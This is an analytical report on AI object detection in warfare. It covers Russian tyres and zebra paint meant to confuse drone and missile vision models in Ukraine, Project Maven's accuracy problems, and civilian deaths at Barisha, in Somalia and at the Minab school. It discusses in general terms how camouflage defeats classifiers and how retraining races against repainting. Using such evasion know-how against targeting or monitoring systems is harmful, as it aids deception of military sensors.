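Since 2023, Russian forces in the Ukraine war have disguised equipment in ways that seem aimed at software rather than at people, though the war has produced no controlled trial like RAND's. The best-known case involves car tyres. In late August 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from the Ukrainian border, showed an odd covering on a couple of bombers, which sharper images showed to be tyres. *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, an article on the military technology website The War Zone, reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on the upper fuselage. On some of the Tu-95s, the tyres extended along the wings.

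### What the tyres were for

The War Zone favours the explanation that the tyres were meant to protect the bombers from the Neptune, an anti-ship missile that Ukraine had just adapted to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the website that the new version flies to a set location by GPS and then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a stored image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match, so using tyres to break up a bomber's infrared outline might save it.

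The timing is consistent with the tyres being a response to the Neptune missile. Ukraine first used the missile's land-attack version on 23 August, against an air defence system in Crimea, and one of the satellite images of the tyres dates from 28 August. Simple drones had repeatedly attacked Engels-2 before then, and no tyres had appeared. However, the Neptune's claimed range was about 400 kilometres, so it could have reached the base only with modifications such as a smaller warhead and more fuel.

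The tyres would be a strange choice of armour against drones, although some observers thought they might serve as a physical shield. Tyres burn well and could turn a small fire started by a drone into a large one. Crews also have to remove them before each flight and put them back afterwards.

A year later, on 13 September 2024, the tyres came up at a public event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). One speaker was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East. She said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

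The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported this as American confirmation of Russia's motive. In her quoted remarks, Moore describes an effect on models but does not name a model or a test, or say what Russia intended. She may also have been referring to different software from the Neptune missile's. A missile that compares its view with one stored picture does not need a learned classifier, although tyres could interfere with either method.

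The tyres on Russian bombers are well documented, and a senior American official has said that they confuse many models. Russia has not explained the practice, so the motive is an inference, though a reasonable one. Nobody has published evidence that the tyres made any particular weapon miss.

### Why tyres could confuse a classifier

A model trained to find bombers in overhead photographs will have learned from images of large, smooth, evenly coloured surfaces with clean edges, and few if any of those images will have shown tyres on the aircraft. Tyres change the aircraft's texture, colour and part of its outline. They also change its heat pattern in infrared, because rubber warms and cools differently from metal. This is a distribution shift like the one that made the US Air Force's missile detector fail, except that an opponent causes it on purpose.

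Putting tyres on bombers requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker needs the model's parameters, or a good substitute, to calculate faint changes to an image, but tyres change the image so much that this precision matters less. Woo and Lee's digital test of car roofs supports this, since random patterns caused most of the drop in detection. Tyres are also a good example of RAND's finding that non-technical methods are often cheaper and better.

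Height is also less of a problem for tyres than for printed patches. RAND's patches failed once the camera could no longer resolve their pattern, but tyres can change a bomber's appearance even when the camera cannot resolve them individually. The first satellite images of Engels-2 were too coarse to identify the covering, yet the bombers already looked unusual. A Tu-95 has a wingspan of about 50 metres, so the altered area is also far larger than a poster on a Jeep.

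The ground crew cannot know whether the tyres have pushed a particular model's score below its threshold, and the model may rely on something they left uncovered, such as the propellers or the angle of the wings.

### The drone strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases, not including Engels-2. It used small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from hidden compartments in lorries. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* calls the operation a major blow to Russia's long-range bombers. The security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed.

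People did much of the steering. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* counts 100 drones and says only that AI tools "probably assisted" them. In Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian charity that supplies military technology, says AI mainly stabilised the drones in flight and supported their operators. According to the security service, software kept some drones flying along a planned route after they lost their signal.

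The losses therefore show very little about whether tyres work against a missile's seeker, because a pilot watching a video feed will recognise a bomber with tyres on it. An undamaged bomber would not be evidence that they work either. A fair comparison would require knowing which aircraft carried tyres and which drones found their own aiming points, and nobody has published either. The raid does illustrate that attackers can generally get around a disguise aimed at software by using a human pilot.

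### Locking on and recognising

Ukrainian drones use machine vision for two tasks, and camouflage affects each differently. The more common task is to follow a target that a person has already picked. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes how the pilot selects an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the connection. The software does not have to identify the object, but simple versions follow a set of pixels and can lose the object when shadows or trees disrupt the tracking.

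Such drones were rare at first. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to a count cited by Breaking Defense (2025). Early results varied. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells vision modules for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%, a preliminary figure. A drone unit commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) called his few tests "quite inconclusive", because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. By October 2026, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units were using Azhnyuk's autonomous drone, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

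The harder task is automatic target recognition, in which the software finds the target itself. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times in March 2026 that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. To protect civilians, an operator at Aero Center always gives the final command to strike.

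Matviyuk has little reason to understate what his own industry can do, so his estimate is more credible than a sales claim. But it is one developer's estimate, no published test supports it, and "capture" could mean either spotting a target or locking on to it.

Ukraine's defence ministry is more optimistic. In June 2026 it said, without giving error rates, that the AI on its "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front, can tell real equipment from decoys. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) lists the clues as geometry, surface texture and heat. These should work against some of Russia's cruder decoys, such as the Tu-95 outlines it has painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, since paint has no height, but less well against a solid decoy with a heater inside.

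Both accounts can be true. Matviyuk was talking about camouflaged targets, many of them presumably dug in near the front, while the ministry was describing drones that hunt lorries and depots far behind it. Requiring several clues before accepting a target, like requiring several sensors to agree, also rejects more decoys but misses more camouflaged vehicles.

### Striped lorries

The middle strike campaign soon prompted a new disguise. In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military lorries painted with black-and-white stripes, and within days others showed a swirling, leaf-like pattern. There is somewhat better evidence of the motive than there was for the tyres. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) reports that pro-Russian bloggers describe the paint as a way to deceive the drones' automatic tracking.

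Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data "would certainly have an effect" on its detector. For instance, a model might have learned to associate Russian lorries with forest green and the letter Z, and the stripes break up the green.

The paint makes a lorry much more conspicuous to people and may not affect infrared cameras, as Newdick (2026) notes in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Ukraine could also train drones to seek out the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Newdick expects the paint to help mainly while a drone is searching on its own, before any person is involved.

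That stage may become more important. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov says that the drones can recognise and attack targets without an operator, although his unit's policy is that a person decides. Automation lets the unit launch several drones at once, but an operator supervising them all cannot watch every video closely. As in RAND's scenario, nobody may then look at a lorry that the software fails to flag.

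In the same interview, published on 9 June, the officer said that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. He has an interest in saying so, and he spoke within two weeks of the first photographs.

### Repainting against retraining

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a model would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and start the cycle again. Moore had made the same point about the tyres. If retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, she said, the effort achieves very little. Her six months was an illustration, not a measurement. The times that others report or estimate vary widely:

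| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From the first Neptune strike on land to the dated image of tyres | 5 days |
| From the first striped lorries to a second pattern | Days |
| An Azov unit's tests of longer-range drones before combat use | About a month |
| RAND's estimate for a software patch, once the defender has detected the attack | Days to weeks |
| Moore's example of slow retraining | 6 months |

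What matters is how the two sides' times compare. Suppose a new disguise stays in use for L weeks, and the defender needs R weeks to notice it, collect images, retrain the model and update the drones. Then:

share of time the model is out of date = R ÷ L (at most 100%)

If Russia changes its paint every eight weeks and Ukraine needs two weeks to update its model, the model is out of date a quarter of the time. If Ukraine needs six months, the model is always out of date. Repainting every lorry in an army also takes time, so L is unlikely to be as short as the single day in Moore's example.

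Ukraine has worked to shorten R. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small models on cheap chips that developers can quickly retrain. Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones* reports that companies can train their models on a constantly updated set of 5 million battlefield images. Neither source gives the time needed to adapt a model to a new disguise. Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that it was "continuously adapting" to Russian camouflage but declined to give details.

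Disguises may last longest if they are rare, because Ukraine will struggle to collect thousands of photographs of painted lorries if Russia paints only a few dozen. Developers could instead add random patterns to existing pictures of lorries, so that the model learns to ignore paint and rely on shape. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to cover an unlimited number of patterns this way. This training would also make the model less selective, so it might mistake civilian lorries for military ones, as both use the same roads and some come from the same manufacturers. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses.

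## Project Maven's object detectors in the field

The Pentagon's Project Maven brought machine-learning object detectors into American targeting. It began in April 2017 by searching drone video for people and vehicles, and every US regional command now uses the software that grew out of it. Maven's detectors have struggled with snow, unfamiliar ground and objects only a few pixels wide, even when no enemy was using tyres or stripes to disguise objects. A strike in Syria also suggests that a detector can contribute to civilian deaths even when it works correctly.

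### A map of war with white dots

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than people could watch. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published a history of Maven in 2026. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from her interviews with the people who ran it.

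Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, wanted detectors that would label objects in drone footage and a digital map that would show them alongside other intelligence. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that Cukor first hoped to get both from Google. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir, a data analysis company, then built the map, which became the Maven Smart System. Clarifai, a start-up whose software had previously recognised wedding cakes, supplied detectors, as did Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others.

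By spring 2026 the Maven Smart System had more than 25,000 accounts, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, and American forces were using it in their campaign against Iran. The Pentagon planned to make it a "programme of record" by the end of September, a status that brings steady funding from Congress.

People use the name Maven for both the detectors and the map that puts their output and other intelligence in one place, which can confuse arguments about how well Maven works. The map may save a headquarters many hours even if the detectors are mediocre.

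### From an image to a rocket launcher

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an army exercise in the summer of 2020 in which soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, studied satellite images that an AI program had just scanned. The program had picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm the selection. Once they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck that fires guided rockets.

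In the Maven Smart System, a detection appears as a white dot on the map. An operator can click on the dot to see what the object is, its coordinates and elevation, and whether it is friendly or hostile. The system draws on about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals, so the operator may be able to check the detection against another source. The software then suggests a weapon, and a commander decides whether to strike.

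RAND expected that combining several sensors would defeat most attacks on a model. A shared map makes it easier to compare data from different sensors, but someone still has to compare them. A dot on the map also looks more certain than the detection it represents, unless the map shows the confidence score. GZERO World, introducing an interview with Manson, warns that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing much of the basis for a recommendation. Operators could therefore rely too heavily on the system even though it formally requires human approval.

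In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found six points in the decision cycle where a person used to act. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three, and at another, the person was becoming a supervisor. Manson points out that military policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision. Military leaders nevertheless often promise that a human will always be "in the loop".

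### What the accuracy figures measured

Published accuracy figures for Maven's detectors range from below 10% to about 80%. In December 2017, the programme sent its first detector to the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. After a week of combat trials, the detector identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a news report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. According to Manson's book, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

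The best-known figures come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. This was not an independent evaluation, because the corps was Maven's partner in putting the software to use, a collaboration that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents as a success story. The figures also leave out false alarms.

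The detectors' percentage scores depend heavily on the labels they use. In one early case, Microsoft decided that finer categories were too hard and limited its detector to two labels, people and vehicles. Experienced analysts can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the difference may be only three pixels. A detector with two labels has an easier task and will usually score better, but it is less useful to a commander who must know whether a person is a fighter or a child.

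These figures are old, and Manson says that the early failures do not represent today's detectors. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over responsibility for the detection work, spoke of major improvements in Defense Daily's *Maven AI/ML Platform Contributing Big Time To Operations, NGA Chief Says*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has no entry for Maven among the department-wide and Army programmes it covers.

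Whether 60% is good enough depends on how people use the detector. Suppose that the 2024 percentages are the shares of targets found, and that Maven and the analysts make their mistakes independently. If the analysts study every image and Maven then points out what they missed, a target escapes only when both overlook it:

share missed = 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4%

If the analysts look only at what Maven flags, both have to find the target:

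share found = 0.60 × 0.84 = about 50%

| How the analysts work | Targets found if Maven finds 60% | Targets found if Maven finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| They study every image without Maven | 84% | 84% |
| They study every image and Maven adds what they missed | 94% | 89% |
| They check only what Maven flags | 50% | 25% |

Maven and the analysts probably make mistakes on many of the same images. Snow, for example, would presumably make analysts less accurate too. This overlap would reduce both the gain from a second look and the loss from filtering.

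Maven can be worth having when there is too much imagery for people to study, even if its detectors are clearly worse than a person. Without a detector, analysts with time for only a tenth of the imagery would find about 8% of the targets. If a detector chose which images they looked at, they would find 50%, provided it did not produce more alarms than they could check. The risk is that the army will assume the images the detector did not flag contain no targets.

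### Snow and unfamiliar ground

Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officers in Europe set up a cell to find Russian equipment and pass its location to the Ukrainians. Manson told Bateman that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks.

On dry ground in strong sun, a vehicle is often a dark shape with crisp edges and a hard shadow, and a detector trained on such images will rely heavily on those features. Snow on a tank's roof makes the tank as bright as the ground around it and blurs its outline, and an overcast sky removes the shadow. A camera that adjusts its exposure for a white field may also turn the exposed parts of the tank almost black, hiding details such as hatches. These changes are a simple example of distribution shift. An analyst can allow for them because he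 or she knows that snow settles on tanks, but the detector has only the patterns from its training.

The display may not alert the operator to the problem, because a tank that the detector misses does not appear on the map. The army can measure the loss of accuracy only by collecting images from the new location and having people label them, which it may not have time to do at the start of a war.

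In Ukraine, the Americans improved Maven's object detectors fairly quickly. They gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better models and retrained them overnight on images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. According to Manson's sources, the Americans later identified Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it.

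The column of tanks was a lucky source of training data because it offered many examples of the right vehicles in the right weather. Models that learn mainly from a convoy on a road may still miss a single tank parked among trees. An enemy that attacks in an unexpected place also benefits because the detectors perform worst at that time, even if it knows nothing about them.

For later work on naval drones, the Pentagon collected a large set of images of Chinese ships and adapted Maven's models to recognise them. The models sometimes succeeded in video demonstrations, but spray on a small boat's lens could make the software lose track of a vessel. People involved told Manson that the military would tolerate more mistakes at sea than in a city, because a weapon that misses at sea usually hits water.

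### The strike at Barisha

On the night of the American raid that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, a farm labourer called Barakat was travelling home through the Syrian village of Barisha. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press. Helicopters attacked them about 300 metres from al-Baghdadi's compound, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

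Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars and the news site The Intercept, combines Manson's account with Barakat's. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

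The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. NPR obtained Pentagon documents and reported in 2023 that the military justified the attack by saying the vehicle showed hostile intent and did not stop after warning shots. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results. The evidence that the passengers were farm workers comes mainly from Barakat and NPR's reporting.

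If Shabibi's reconstruction is right, the detector correctly reported a vehicle. An accuracy test would score this as a success for Maven and a miss for the human observers. But detecting a vehicle does not show whether the people inside pose a threat. Better detection can't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a more sensitive detector will also find more of the residents who happen to be driving past a raid.

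The public accounts do not establish how much the commander's decision depended on Maven's alert and how much on the vehicle's behaviour afterwards. Barakat and his friends might have got home if nobody had noticed their vehicle. But the same alert could have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had been carrying fighters to al-Baghdadi's defence.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes. Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the counts in the table, and the ratios are calculated from them.

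| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths.

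Maven could have affected either number. Finding more targets, one of its aims, could lead to more strikes even if every detection was correct, and misidentifying people or vehicles could increase the harm per strike. The evidence for the second effect is weak on statistical grounds alone. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate had stayed the same and the strikes were independent of each other, a difference this large in either direction would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

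The choice of records also affects the totals. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older summary of the whole campaign since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents where Airwars judged the reporting fair or American forces confirmed the harm. The new analysis counts at least 104 in four years alone, so it must use different criteria or additional records. American forces had admitted only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

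A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which, according to The Intercept (2020), removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these changes. An investigation of 884 operations using Airwars data, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, likewise linked civilian casualties to the rules on who can authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept.

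The new designation came nine months before Maven arrived, so the earlier period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Comparing only March to December 2017 with the period after Maven would separate the two changes better, but it would leave few strikes to compare.

The number of strikes has also varied by president. *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, in The Nation, counts 48 in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden. Maven spread through the American military during Biden's presidency, while strikes in Somalia fell by about three-quarters. The detectors may have helped to find targets, but political decisions seem to have influenced how often the United States attacked far more than the detectors did.

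Maven arrived at Baledogle, but analysts quickly stopped using it because its labels were distracting. The detector labelled everything in view and examined each video frame separately, so labels flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Maven's managers sent someone who understood the analysts' work to win them over, and they began adjusting the display, for example by choosing an outline that would not cover a weapon on someone's shoulder. Analysts therefore made little or no use of Maven for an unknown part of the "after" period.

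Shabibi's analysis cannot show that Maven caused the rise in civilian harm. That would require knowing which strikes used a Maven detection and comparing them with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses this information, and the article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Even a public statement that Maven helped to identify targets may not establish AI's role in a particular strike. After American attacks in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon eventually admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When investigators asked about the role of AI, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026).

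Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is fair. But the same confounding changes mean the figures cannot rule out a benefit, since even more civilians might have died under the looser rules without Maven.

### The case for Maven

Maven's supporters point to the failures of earlier wars. Cukor served in Afghanistan, where he thought the United States had plenty of firepower but too little information about where to use it. He and others argued that detectors would protect civilians and soldiers by helping people make fewer mistakes. This is a serious argument, since human analysts were already missing things and commanders were hitting the wrong targets.

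Maven's supporters can point to real successes in Somalia and Ukraine. In Somalia, a detector spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which changed the minds of some sceptics on Maven's own team. The Ukraine example is stronger because the models got better at detecting missile launchers after retraining. These cases are evidence of better detection but not of fewer civilian deaths. At Barisha, a similar success apparently preceded the deaths of two farm workers.

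Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* similarly said that the Maven Smart System gives civilians a "better layer of protection". The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine. The software is a poor substitute for specialists in civilian harm because they look into questions that an object detector does not address, such as who uses a building or road.

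Some people who spoke to Manson made the more testable argument that Maven could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and so lets investigators trace a decision afterwards. If those records are that complete, the Pentagon could use them to identify the strikes that began with a Maven detection and compare the civilian harm with that from other strikes under the same rules. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a comparison.

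## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American target database listed the building as a military site, which it had once been, and the outdated label went uncorrected through a fast process that relied on the Maven Smart System. Nobody has shown that an object detector or other learned classifier misidentified the school. Officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says this was not its responsibility.

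### The attack and the dead

Parents were arriving to take their children home when the missiles hit. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father waiting at the door, remembered arriving at about 11:20, so the exact time is uncertain. The blast threw him backwards, and when he got up the entrance had collapsed. Both his sons, aged 7 and 8, died.

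President Trump suggested that Iran had fired the missiles, but Iran is not known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had blamed an American "targeting error" (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Report*). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

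The early death tolls were higher than the later ones. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* cites an Iranian Red Crescent figure of 175 dead, which Reuters could not confirm. Iranian state media gave 168. In an early CNN report, Edwards, Bordeaux and colleagues took this to count only children, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total.

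In April the prosecutor in Minab put the final toll at 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the victims as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (Pfeiffer, 2026). Shalev reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. These lower figures are probably more reliable because they came after the rescue work and because the prosecutor specified who the victims were. However, the prosecutor works for a government at war, and there is no agreed final count.

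### An old label in the target database

The school was inside the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the surrounding city. The building was once part of the base, but satellite images show that it became a school over several years. The dates below come from The Washington Post and from The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation.

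| Date | Change or event |
|---|---|
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall and separate entrances divide the school from the base |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Images show bright paint, a football field and assembly areas |
| 2019 | An American intelligence analyst records changes to the site |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the other buildings |
| February 2026 | The target database still lists the site as an IRGC facility |

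The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils and painted walls.

The analyst's 2019 observation never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst entered it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has been developing an automated replacement, MARS, but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB either, so the problem was not limited to the analyst's tool.

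Each site in the database has an identification number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. It may be part of the problem that even insiders are unsure which office is responsible. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years but did not change the entry.

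Old satellite images may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. That would date them to around early 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed a football field. Either the officials' images were older or less clear than the report suggests, or they contained signs of a school that nobody recognised. If so, newer images alone might not have saved the school, because reviewers expecting a naval base would still have had to question the site's label.

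### More than 1,000 targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and had hit 5,500 by 11 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the target list. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours listing proposed targets and checking whether each suited the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

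Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that speed is easier to justify against a missile launcher that is about to move than against a building. She added that the United States had chosen when to attack and was not responding to an emergency. The school had stood in the same place for about a decade. Planners would have lost little by taking an extra day to check that site, although delaying the whole operation might have given Iran time to prepare.

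The target still had to pass through the military's approval process, known as the "kill chain", which involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the IRGC label remained high throughout. The military can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

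Another possible check was a review by the military's teams of civilian harm specialists. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up "no strike" lists that include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. No specialist from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and no rule required such a review.

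Even the original team would have been short of time. Suppose that the specialists had three days to review 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours a day:

time per target with one specialist = 36 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2 minutes

time per target with ten specialists = 360 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 22 minutes

A reviewer with two minutes barely has time to read the file. In twenty-two minutes, the reviewer could also look at a recent image and search the internet for the site's name, which might have been enough to identify the school in Minab.

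### What Maven did

People familiar with the operation told The Washington Post in March that Maven had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American version also contained Claude, Anthropic's large language model. According to The Decoder, the two systems together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The school's site appears to have been labelled a base before Maven recommended it. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Bloomberg later reported that the site was entered into Maven with its old IRGC label and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

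Early reports therefore tended to blame people rather than software. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than a person can. The school appeared even in Iranian business listings.

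Albergotti makes a good case that software could have caught the error, but his description of the process shows why it probably did not. Reviewers looked over targets in the last day or two before a strike and would normally ask for a computer comparison of the images if they noticed something odd. A reviewer whose old picture matched the target's label would have had no reason to ask. The procedure is useful for settling doubts but can't find an error that nobody suspects. A comparison that ran automatically on every target would have had a better chance of finding it.

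Six months later, Bloomberg published an account that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Those familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. They also blamed the old records, the rush and the cuts to civilian protection. Over-reliance on AI is a human mistake, so blaming it is compatible with blaming people.

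Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flawed intelligence, and that no evidence showed Maven had caused the strike. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said that users can come to expect a system to do things outside its formal role.

Both accounts could be accurate, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users wrongly believe that it does more. Palantir has an interest in blaming the data, and some officials may have an interest in blaming the software. After the strike, Palantir added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven previously lacked such a check or had a weaker one, but it does not suggest that Palantir had promised one.

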